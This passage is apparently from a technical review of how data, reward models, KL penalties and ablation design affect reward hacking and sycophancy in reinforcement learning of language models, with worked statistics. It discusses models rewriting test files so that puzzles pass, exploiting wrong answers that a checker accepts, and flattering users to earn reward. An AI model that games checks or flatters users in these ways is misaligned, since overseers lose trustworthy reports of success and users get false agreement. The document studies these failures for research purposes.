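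The prompts used in reinforcement learning also affect hacking. When the training prompts told the model to override the test, it did so nearly every time, but hacking almost disappeared when the evaluation prompts left out that instruction. The order of the prompts can also have an effect. In the SimHack experiments, a different curriculum delayed hacking.

### Wrong answers that many prompts share

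Besides contamination, the data can lead to hacking when the mistakes a model tends to make match the mistakes its checking program accepts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible response.

The model sees 64 multiplications, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and answers each with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each multiplication, the checking program accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer is different for every multiplication at one extreme and the same, say 97, for all 64 at the other. The false-positive rate is 1 in 99 in every case, so an audit that only counted the program's errors would not reveal the difference.

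The team first trained a small transformer on data that included the accepted wrong answers 3 percent of the time. The model gave the right answer 44 percent of the time. Its hack fraction (the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over prompts) was 0.128.

In theory, reinforcement learning should not change this fraction. The right answer and the accepted wrong answer both earn a reward of 1, so the closed-form optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, whatever the KL coefficient. Training can depart from this optimum because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to the others.

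#### How shared weights push an answer up or down

An update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt. Let V be the pass rate, the probability that the program accepts a response, and assume it is the same for every prompt. A wrong answer scores 1 − V above average if the program accepts it and V below average if the program rejects it.

Suppose the policy gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and whatever it learns on one prompt carries over equally to all the others. If m prompts accept the answer, the total push on it is proportional to

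m(1 − V) − (64 − m)V = m − 64V

The answer becomes more likely only if the share of prompts on which it is accepted, m/64, exceeds the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.5, an answer accepted on 48 prompts gets a push of +16, and one accepted on 16 gets −16. The pass rate rises during training, which raises the threshold. At a pass rate of 0.9, the answer must be accepted on at least 58 prompts to become more likely, so training can first amplify a wrong answer and later suppress it.

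A real model gives the wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others, and the prompts where it does so more often have more influence. The formula also covers only the direct effect on that one answer. Li and colleagues found that the other effects of shared weights were about as large, so the formula explains the direction of the push better than its size.

#### Results at different learning rates

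At the learning rate the team selected, the hack fraction fell from 0.128 to 0.025 during training when every prompt had its own wrong answer, and rose to 0.160 when all prompts shared one. Accuracy was 97.4 percent in the first case and 84.0 percent in the second. The fall in hacking was consistent, but the rise was not. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, slightly below the starting value.

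The next table gives the change in hack fraction at four learning rates with Adam, a standard optimizer.

| Learning rate | A different wrong answer for each prompt | One wrong answer for all prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.052 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 0.130 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 0.698 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 0.659 |

Sharing the wrong answer leads to more hacking at every learning rate, but whether training increases or reduces hacking depends on both settings. At a learning rate of 0.003, training reduces hacking when the wrong answer isn't shared and greatly increases it when it is.

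An engineer could not tell from the reward how much the model was hacking. With one wrong answer for all prompts, the final pass rate rounded to 100 percent at each of the three higher learning rates, although the hack fraction ranged from 0.16 to nearly 1.

To test whether shared weights were responsible, the team gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer. This reduced the effect of each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer from 0.021 to 0.002. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the separate copies kept 95.9 percent accuracy.

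The team also ran a factorial experiment that varied two factors, each over an eightfold range: the number of prompts that share a wrong answer and the number of wrong answers accepted per prompt. The first accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the log-odds of hacking and the second for 12 percent. The number of errors a checking program makes is therefore a limited guide to how much hacking it will cause. In a related test, two repairs each removed 64 accepted errors. At a learning rate of 0.003, removing the wrong answer shared by all prompts left accuracy 38 points higher than removing the separate wrong answers. At 0.001, the gap was 8 points.

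#### Where the training data puts the mistakes

In the main experiment, changing the checking program also changed the training data, because the demonstrations included each wrong answer only on prompts where the program accepted it. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained one starting model per seed on data that included the same wrong answer on every prompt, then changed only which prompts the program accepted it on.

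Training now suppressed the answer much more than it did with a separate policy for each prompt, even when the answer was accepted on half the prompts. The suppression disappeared only when the answer was accepted on every prompt. When it was accepted on a quarter of the prompts, those prompts held about a quarter of the model's total probability of giving it, compared with 68 percent in the main experiment, so the prompts where it was rejected had far more influence. Two models trained with the same checking program can differ in how much they hack because their earlier data contained the same mistake on different prompts.

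#### A KL penalty that made things worse

A KL penalty also keeps the hack fraction close to its starting value. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced the hack fraction by 0.104. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 eliminated this reduction, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Roughly 10 of the 16 points lost correspond to the return of wrong answers that the program accepts. The rest were presumably lost on prompts where the penalty kept the policy from abandoning answers that the program rejects.

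The KL penalty should help where training would otherwise amplify a wrong answer, so raising the KL coefficient may help with some patterns of errors and hurt with others. The team varied the coefficient only at a learning rate of 0.001, where amplification was slight at most, so it did not test the penalty where training clearly amplifies wrong answers.

These results come from a model that has about 100,000 parameters, gives two-character answers, and had already learned the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. They show how shared weights can produce such interactions, but not how large the interactions are in a full-sized language model.

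### Is hacking inherited from the starting model?

Some research on RLVR suggests that the starting model matters much more than the optimization. Li and colleagues summarize a preregistered study by Zhang (2026) that compared training on leaky test suites with training on hardened ones. The study suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that the trained model writes, and it found that the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow within individual tasks. Li and colleagues also cite work in which random errors in up to 20 percent of rewards changed the final validation reward by less than a point.

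If hacking is mostly inherited, an engineer should look for the cause in the base model and the demonstrations, and changing the KL coefficient or the learning rate will have little effect. The closed-form optimum supports this view because it leaves the hack fraction unchanged.

But inheritance in this strict sense cannot explain the puzzle experiment. Suppose a model hacks a puzzle 1 percent of the time and solves it correctly 30 percent of the time. If reinforcement learning only removed the failures and kept the ratio of hacks to correct solutions, the hack rate would end at about 3 percent. For it to end at 96 percent, hacks would have to be 24 times as likely as correct solutions before training. Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked before reinforcement learning, and its share of correct solutions fell as hacking increased.

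These findings are compatible on the kind of exploit that appears, but they differ on whether training makes it more frequent. Qwen2.5-7B inherited its exploit from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning made it far more common. Zhang found that trained models write the same wrong programs as their base models, but that these programs did not become more common within tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how many prompts the same exploit works on. A wrong program that passes because of a gap in one task's test suite is useless for other tasks, whereas rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. Their theory predicts that training will amplify the second kind of exploit more, which fits both results. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the relevant shares in either study. The match is also not exact, because their own small model suppressed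 errors specific to one prompt, whereas Zhang found that the share stayed about the same.

A sensible first step in diagnosis is to check whether an exploit works on many prompts. If it does, a low hack rate in the starting model is little reassurance.

### Which reward model suits which starting policy

In RLHF, the starting policy determines how much training can learn from the reward model's graded scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this through reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. If nearly all the policy's responses get the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

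They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

This applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, but the comparison makes sense only for reward models on the same scale.

Suppose users like two styles of explanation equally, a derivation and a worked example. One reward model gives 1 to derivations and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for worked examples. A policy that writes derivations 20 percent of the time and worked examples 0.01 percent of the time has a reward variance of 0.16 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second. The lower bound on its training time is about 12 times as high with the second. A policy with these percentages swapped would learn faster with the second model. Razin and colleagues prove such a reversal for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter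 for each response.

#### Mixing preference data from different sources

The mix of preference data also affects reward variance. The team trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own responses rather than responses from a public dataset. The table shows three of the five mixes.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the public dataset (%) |
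|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |

The last of the three reward models scores best on the public dataset, but it separates the policy's own responses least and ranks them least accurately. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy on both the policy's own responses and the public dataset. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had altered to rank responses perfectly while giving them nearly equal scores. Gold reward rose much more slowly with that model than with less accurate ones.

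Fast early improvement does not prevent later hacking. With longer training on the imperfect reward models, gold reward levelled off sooner than when training on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell. A team that compared reward models after one pass could therefore choose one that does worse later.

#### Four reward models and several policies

Razin and colleagues crossed four public reward models with several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families, with three runs for each combination. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed between policies, which is direct evidence of an interaction in RLHF training. However, the policies differed in model family, size and fine-tuning data, so the experiment does not show whether the data mix caused the interaction.

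With every starting policy, RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the lowest score on a standard benchmark, had the highest reward variance and produced the largest increase in proxy reward. That increase did not translate into higher gold reward. An engineer could have found the problem with this reward model using any of the starting policies.

A team that fine-tunes a new starting policy on different demonstrations should still remeasure reward variance. This only requires sampling and scoring responses, so it takes far less compute than a training run.

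### Sycophancy and the starting policy

The result of Shapira and colleagues on when the optimum amplifies a behavior also gives the exact size of the shift in sycophancy. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that agree with the user's false belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and M₀ the same average over responses that correct the user. Training changes the share of agreement by

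p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

The sign depends on M₁ − M₀, which combines the reward with the KL coefficient β. The starting policy determines both p and the kinds of agreeing and correcting responses that make up the two averages.

The scores in this example are invented. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives 98 percent of agreeing responses a 0, but the other 2 percent flatter the user in a particular way and get a 4. The table shows the percentage of responses that agree with the user after training.

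| Agreement before training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 89 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 4 |

The strong penalty reduces agreement in every row, and the weak penalty increases it. This is the same reversal described earlier for a few responses with extreme scores. Demonstrations that teach the model to correct users reduce the damage but do not reverse it, since even a model that begins at 5 percent agreement ends at 30 percent under the weak penalty.

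Demonstrations can reverse the effect of weakening the KL penalty if they change the kind of agreeing response the model writes. If they removed the flattering 2 percent, the weak penalty would lower agreement from 50 to 12 percent. Weakening the penalty would then help with one set of demonstrations and do harm with another, even though both starting policies agree with users equally often.

Preference comparisons determine the reward model's scores, but Shapira and colleagues show that the share in which annotators preferred agreement is not enough to predict whether the model will favor agreement on average. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing responses each beat a correction 70 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so bad that they each win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63 percent of all comparisons. But a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the log-odds of winning,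 which average −0.16, so agreement gets the lower average score. Adding or removing a few very bad responses can therefore change whether the reward model favors agreement on average.

They also derive a penalty that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep sycophancy from rising. It equals β·log(M₁/M₀), or zero if training would not increase agreement. In the example, it is zero at β = 2 and about 1.05 at β = 0.5. A team that set the penalty under a strong KL constraint would have to recalculate it after relaxing the constraint.

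The joint dependence on the KL coefficient and the starting policy follows from the formula and has not been measured in training. Apart from the best-of-N tests described earlier, the experiments only compared one PPO-trained model with the model it started from. The trained model was more sycophantic, which is consistent with the theory, but results from a single trained model cannot show how the two combine.

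### Preference data from repeated rounds

Many teams run RLHF in rounds, retraining the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's responses before they optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to carry over from one round to the next. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and small proxy reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators. They ran each configuration for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

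They compared three ways of choosing data for the new reward model: using only the latest comparisons, pooling those from all rounds, and sampling a fixed number across all rounds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed to negative values once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three methods avoided this collapse. Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

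Pooling changes both the mix and the amount of data, because it gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the other methods. Sampling, which changes the mix at a fixed size, did only slightly better than using the latest data. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from the amount of data, not its variety. This fits the joint law for comparisons and KL budget, in which more comparisons let a policy gain from moving further. But Wolf's team kept the KL coefficient at 0.0001 throughout, so the experiment does not show whether pooled data would justify a different one.

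The best way of combining reward models from earlier rounds depended on their size. With 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone, but with 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved greatly and came close to the results of pooling the data. A team that rejected these methods after testing them on the smaller models would have missed most of their benefit.

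Results also depended on which policy each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its original fine-tuned version before each round, reward models trained on sampled data led to better results every time. When they used the same sampling method but continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its responses became less varied, which left less to learn from.

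The first series shows that this way of choosing data can work, but an engineer who saw only the second might blame the sampled data. The results may differ partly because each new batch of comparisons comes from the current policy, so a policy that has already gone wrong also determines the next reward model's training data.

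## Why adding a component and removing it give different answers

Researchers usually test each component of a recipe with one of two kinds of ablation. A forward ablation adds the component to a plain baseline, and a leave-one-out ablation removes it from the finished recipe. The results can differ a lot because a component may duplicate something else in the finished recipe or work only in combination with the others.

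### Two conditional effects

In the notation of the earlier two-by-two tables, A is the component and B is the rest of the recipe, with B at 0 in the plain version and 1 in the finished one. The forward ablation measures y10 − y00, and the leave-one-out ablation measures y11 − y01. The difference between these two effects is the interaction between A and B, so the ablations agree only if the component has no interactions or its interactions cancel.

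If components interact only in pairs, the full recipe gains M + P over the baseline, where M is the sum of the forward effects and P is the sum of the pairwise interactions. Removing a component loses its own effect and all its interactions, so the leave-one-out losses add up to M + 2P, with every interaction counted twice. The full recipe's gain is therefore halfway between M and M + 2P. In the invented failure, these totals are 4 and 104 points, and the difference of 54 points is halfway between them.

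*CADENCE* (2026), which proposes training a language model on its own responses with a teacher's guidance, gives totals of this kind for grade-school math. Removing its components one at a time lowers accuracy by a total of 18.5 points, but removing them all together lowers it by only 6.7. If only pairs interact, P is 11.8 and M is −5.1, so adding the components singly to the bare recipe would on balance lower accuracy, which suggests that they depend on one another.

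*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite pattern in self-distillation, where the teacher is a version of the model itself. It tested five components separately on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their separate gains in average score over SDFT, an earlier self-distillation method, add up to 8.5 points, but a recipe with all five gained only 3.2. These totals are approximate because SDFT may differ from UniSD in ways other than the five components. They suggest that the components provide many of the same benefits.

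### ScaleRL

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of ablation. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours developing ScaleRL, a recipe for RLVR on math problems. They used no KL penalty and measured the share of held-out problems the policy solved, but did not measure reward hacking.

They summarized each run with a curve that relates the pass rate R to the compute C:

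R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling the run approaches, and C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain. A larger B means a steeper rise.

Khatri and colleagues ran the forward ablations on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They first chose a way to generate responses and train on them in parallel, and made it part of the baseline. They then tested other choices separately against this baseline and combined the best ones. For the leave-one-out ablations, they reversed one choice at a time in the combined recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

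#### Numerical precision

ScaleRL generates responses on some GPUs and updates the policy on others. The two groups run different code, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors can distort the ratio. Using 32-bit numbers (FP32) in the layer that computes the probabilities reduces the errors.

Adding FP32 to the baseline raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the full recipe made little difference, since the ceilings of all the leave-one-out runs were within the 0.02 margin of error. The effect of FP32 was therefore at least 0.07 smaller with the rest of the recipe in place. Yet FP32 helped the full recipe on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

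The two ablations also differed in length. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits exclude roughly the first 1,500. The ceiling of 0.52 is therefore extrapolated from a short stretch of training, which makes the size of the 0.09 gain less certain than its direction.

#### The loss

The choice of loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates, shows a similar pattern. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound. CISPO, the loss that Khatri and colleagues chose, includes every token in the update but caps each token's weight. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling considerably on the baseline, but switching back to DAPO in the full recipe left the ceiling about the same.

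FP32 and CISPO may partly substitute for each other. Khatri and colleagues report that FP32 helps DAPO-style losses a great deal by reducing numerical instability. Small errors probably matter less with CISPO, because it has no clipping bound that could cut off a token's update. But the leave-one-out runs removed only one of them at a time. If both protect against the same problem, a team could find that it can do without either one, drop both and bring the problem back.

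### Why keep components that look redundant?

Khatri and colleagues argue that a component with little effect in one recipe can still prevent instability in another, and the result on Scout supports this. They also found that CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping bound changed the ceiling it reached. CISPO therefore needs less tuning, even if a well-tuned DAPO can reach the same ceiling.

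The leave-one-out runs differed more in efficiency than in ceiling. To compare efficiency, the team refitted all the curves with the ceiling fixed at their average. The fitted exponent B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If a run has made half its possible gain, doubling the compute brings it to 80 percent of that gain with CISPO and 77 percent with DAPO.

Testing single changes produced a strong and predictable recipe despite interactions between the components. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed its extension. ScaleRL also had a higher fitted ceiling than four recipes based on published work. No single reversal the team tried in the leave-one-out runs clearly improved the recipe, but a recipe that differs from it in two or more choices might still be better.

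Leave-one-out tests can also exaggerate a component's importance, because researchers have usually tuned the other settings with that component in place. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from recorded data, replaced components first with all other settings fixed and then with some of those settings retuned. Retuning recovered some, but not all, of the lost performance.

For reward hacking, the greater danger is dismissing a safeguard because it wasn't needed under the test conditions. In the crossed experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty prevented a collapse for the larger policy when a language model graded the answers. A leave-one-out test that used only the answer-checking program would have made the penalty look useless for that policy.

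### Techniques that depend on the model and the data

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, studied when common techniques help. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems of varying difficulty. For each size, they used a base model and an aligned model, which had already been trained further to follow instructions.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
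|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping bound from 20 to 28 percent | Aligned models | Base models, which did worse |
| Giving every token equal weight instead of every response | Base models | Aligned models, which usually did worse |
| Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, with much less benefit |
| No longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, with little difference |

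The first result occurred because clipping affected only about 0.3 percent of tokens in the base models, so raising the bound could change little. The best bound was 32 percent for the smaller aligned model, the highest value tested, and 28 percent for the larger one.

The last result occurs because the standard deviation shrinks as the share of correct answers approaches 100 percent. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the size of the updates. If 99 percent are correct, it is about 0.1, and dividing by it makes the updates about ten times as large. The model soon reaches this range on easy problems, and training can then become unstable.

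These experiments show how a technique's effect depends on the model and data, but most don't show how techniques affect one another. They also cover only one model family. Liu and colleagues combined two techniques that had each worked well on base models in the separate tests. The combination outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on those models, so the separate tests were enough to identify a useful pair.

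A technique can also fail when researchers move it from one recipe to another. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, added DAPO's penalty for very long responses to a plain recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at 50 percent instead of 55, and entropy fell from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6. When they also added a checking program meant to reject fewer correct answers, accuracy leveled off at 45 percent. They never tested the program without the penalty, so the second drop could come from the program alone or from combining the two.

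### Averaging over the order of addition

Shapley values are one way to divide a recipe's total gain among its components. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which a team could add the components.

Suppose a plain recipe solves 50 percent of test problems. Higher precision alone raises this to 60 percent, a new loss alone raises it to 56, and both together raise it to 62.

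| Order | Gain from precision | Gain from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Precision first | 10 | 2 |
| Loss first | 6 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 4 |

The forward effects add up to 16 and the leave-one-out effects to 8. The Shapley values add up to 12, the total gain. With two components, each component's Shapley value is the average of its forward and leave-one-out effects.

For n components, let v(S) be the result with the set S of components added. The Shapley value of component i is

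φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n · C(n − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four components, the forward and leave-one-out effects each have weight 1/4, and the six conditional effects with one or two other components present each have weight 1/12. The main effect in a full factorial design gives all eight effects weight 1/8.

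If components interact at most in pairs, these two averages are equal, and both lie midway between the forward and leave-one-out effects. Four components then need only ten runs: the baseline, the full recipe, four runs that each add one component to the baseline, and four that each remove one from the full recipe. Without that assumption, the calculation needs a run for every combination of components. ScaleRL combines eight main choices, so testing every combination would take 256 runs, or about 4.1 million GPU-hours at 16,000 per run.

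### When ablation and tunability disagree

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to analyze a learning algorithm's settings in two ways. Its ablation analysis switches subsets of settings from their defaults to the values in a particular tuned recipe, and divides that recipe's gain among the settings. Its tunability analysis finds the best score achievable by freely tuning each subset with the other settings left at their defaults.

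The two analyses gave different results for a transformer language model with four settings to tune. In the ablation analysis, most of the tuned recipe's gain came from the initial learning rate. The learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important in the tunability analysis, with a negative interaction between them. The search had improved the model through the learning rate, but tuning the momentum could have given a similar gain.

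In a made-up example, the default recipe scores 60, tuning either the learning rate or the momentum alone raises the score to 70, and tuning both raises it to 71. If the finished recipe changed only the learning rate, the ablation analysis attributes all 10 points to the learning rate and none to the momentum. In the tunability analysis, each setting adds 10 points if tuned first and 1 point if tuned second, so each has a Shapley value of 5.5.

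An RLHF team could make the same mistake with a repair. If raising the KL coefficient stopped the hacking, ablating the repaired recipe would lead the team to credit the coefficient, even if a better reward model would have worked just as well.

Both analyses also depend on the defaults. If the default settings are the best possible, tunability is zero for every setting, even those where a bad value could do a lot of damage.

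### What an average hides

Shapley values are less useful to a team repairing one particular run, because the team needs the conditional effect of each change given that run's other settings. In the earlier case, where the failure requires three changed settings at once, each setting has a Shapley value of 18 points. But reversing any one of them in the failed recipe removes all 54 points, and introducing any one of them into the healthy recipe adds none.

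Reversing one change at a time in the failed recipe measures that effect directly. It can still miss the cause if two changes are each enough to produce the failure. Suppose either a weak reward model or contaminated data raises the hack rate to 56 percent, and having both raises it no further. Reversing either change alone then has no effect, so both look harmless. Adding each change separately to the healthy recipe would show that each causes the failure, and reversing both together would fix it.

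## How noise and the choice of measure create or hide interactions

Calculating an interaction takes four results, and its size depends on their units and errors. Two teams with the same data can disagree about whether two settings interact if one uses percentages and the other log-odds. Chance differences between training runs can also produce an apparent interaction, as can a detector that misses more hacks under one setting than under another.

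### Percentages and log-odds

Suppose a policy hacks its reward on 1 percent of prompts, and each of two changes alone raises the rate to 5 percent. Both changes together raise it to 21.5 percent. The table compares this result with the rate expected if the effects added up on each of three scales.

| Scale | Effect of each change alone | Expected rate with both (%) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
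| Percentage points | +4 points | 9 | +12.5 points |
| Log-odds | Odds multiplied by 5.2 | 21.5 | None |
| Logarithm of the rate | Rate multiplied by 5 | 25 | Negative |

The two changes strengthen each other on the first scale, act independently on the second and slightly weaken each other on the third, and all three descriptions are accurate.

The closed-form optimum is a reason to use log-odds when explaining a failure. Demonstrations change the starting policy's log-odds, and the reward model changes how much training adds to them, so the two effects add. In the earlier sycophancy example, training under the weak penalty raised agreement by 39 percentage points from 50 percent, but by only 3.5 points from 0.5 percent. The increase in log-odds was 2.1 in both cases.

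Percentages are the better scale for judging harm, since the number of users who receive a bad response is proportional to the rate. A team should choose its main scale before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can pick the one that gives the answer it expected.

Some published interactions are large enough to appear on either scale. When Ono and colleagues combined their new method with retraining of the reward model, the win rate was 62.3 percent. Adding the separate gains predicts 96.6 percent if they are measured in points and 88 percent if they are measured in log-odds.

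### Reversals, averages and thresholds

If each change moves the outcome in the same direction at both levels of the other setting, some order-preserving change of scale removes the interaction from a two-by-two table. In the first worked example, halving the KL coefficient added 5 points with the weaker reward model and 15 with the stronger one. It doubled the log-odds in both cases, so the interaction disappears when the outcome is measured as the logarithm of the log-odds.

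No order-preserving transformation of the scale can remove a reversal. Halving the KL coefficient lowered the probability of a correction from 0.27 to 0.12 with the faulty reward model and raised it from 0.73 to 0.88 with the good one. An order-preserving transformation f keeps f(0.12) below f(0.27) and f(0.88) above f(0.73). The effect of halving the coefficient therefore stays negative with the faulty model and positive with the good one, so the two effects cannot be equal.

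This guarantee does not cover averages taken after changing the scale. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the hack fraction in the experiment by Li and colleagues rose by 0.028 on average during training, though this was within the noise. In the same runs, the average log-odds of the accepted wrong answer against the right one fell by 3.7. Training had made the wrong answer the likelier one on 16 percent of prompts and very unlikely on many others. A fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent hardly changes an average of probabilities but lowers the log-odds by 4.6. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, both measures fell, so the direction of training's effect differed between the two conditions only on the hack fraction.

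A threshold can create an interaction from additive effects. Suppose people notice sycophancy only when a model scores above 10, the old model scores 4, and each of three changes adds 3 points. One change gives 7, two give 10 and all three give 13. Anyone who recorded only whether people noticed would find every change harmless alone and in pairs, and conclude that the three interact. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have failed in this way. A threshold can also hide a reversal if all four results of a two-by-two test fall on the same side of it, but it cannot create one.

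A limit on the length of training has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset of hacking when a run never reaches the 50 percent mark. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, hacking normally reaches that mark at step 80, and each of two precautions delays it by 80 steps. Together they would delay it to step 240, but the recorded onset would be step 200, so their effects would appear to overlap by 40 steps.

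### How many runs an interaction takes

In a balanced two-by-two design with n runs per combination, each average has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The interaction adds and subtracts four such averages:

variance of (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = 4σ²/n

A main effect is half the sum of the same two differences, so its variance is σ²/n, a quarter of the interaction's. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many. Defining the interaction as half the difference doesn't make it easier to detect, because this halves the estimate along with its standard error.

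Suppose σ is 0.16, measured as a share of responses that hack. For a standard error of 0.10 on the interaction, the team needs

n = 4 × 0.16² / 0.10² = 10.24

runs per combination, or about 41 in all. Even then, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction only if the true value were about 0.28. With three runs per combination, the standard error is 0.18, and an estimated interaction of 30 points could easily be chance.

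Grading more prompts does little to reduce this error, because most of it comes from differences between training runs, and more graded responses from one policy don't add a run. If about 16 percent of responses show reward hacking, the sampling error is 0.037 with 100 graded responses and 0.012 with 1,000. Combined with a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs, the total error is 0.164 with 100 responses and 0.160 with 1,000.

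### Variation between seeds

The standard deviation of 0.16 comes from the ten runs by Li and colleagues with one shared wrong answer. Those runs ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, and a single run accounts for about three quarters of the variance. The other nine ended at or below 0.22, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. At 0.07, the same precision would take eight runs instead of 41.

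The team can't simply discard the outlier, because collapsing in one run out of ten is part of how the recipe behaves. Rare collapses are especially misleading in small experiments. If one run in ten collapses whatever the settings, a twelve-run experiment has a 38 percent chance of containing exactly one collapse. With three runs per combination, that collapse would raise one of the four averages by about 15 points and change the estimated interaction by the same amount. Publishing every run, as Li's team did, lets readers see whether an interaction depends on a single outlier.

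The amount of noise can depend on the settings. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.016, a tenth as large. Deng and colleagues found similar differences between recipes in language models. When the problems most prone to hacking came last, the median onset in five runs differed from that in five other runs by 45 percent on average, compared with 9 percent when easy problems came first.

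A team that knows which combinations are noisy can save runs by repeating the quiet ones less. Suppose two of the four combinations have a standard deviation of 0.16 and the other two 0.016. Six runs of each combination, 24 in all, give a standard error of 0.093 on the interaction. Six runs of each noisy combination and two of each quiet one give 0.094 with 16 runs.

Li's models are tiny, so their spread can't be used to estimate that of a large model. For ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues used three runs of the same recipe to set a margin of ±0.02 on the fitted ceiling. An interaction is calculated from four ceilings, so its margin is ±0.04 if their errors are independent and equally large. The estimated gain from higher numerical precision differed by at least 0.07 between the baseline and the full recipe, which exceeds that margin. But the unstable baseline may vary more than the full recipe,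 and three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If the errors are normal, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

#### Reward models that differ only in their seed

In RLHF, the reward model adds its own chance variation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons but gave very different rewards once a policy had been optimized against one of them, so a policy could gain reward from one model and none from another. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, so a lot of the useful variation arises before training on preferences begins.

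An experiment that compares one weak reward model with one strong one cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of the seed, no matter how many policies it trains on each. Policies trained on the two models may reach peak gold reward at different KL distances because the models learned different quirks. To attribute the difference to quality, researchers need several reward models at each level of quality, with separate policies trained on each. The standard deviation of 5.4 points that Ono and colleagues measured combines the variation due to new reward models with the variation due to new policies and data.

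### One run per combination

With one run for each of the four combinations of two settings, the average, the two main effects and the interaction fit the four results exactly, leaving no data to estimate the noise. In larger grids with one run per combination, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from noise either, as a 2026 study of pretraining illustrates.

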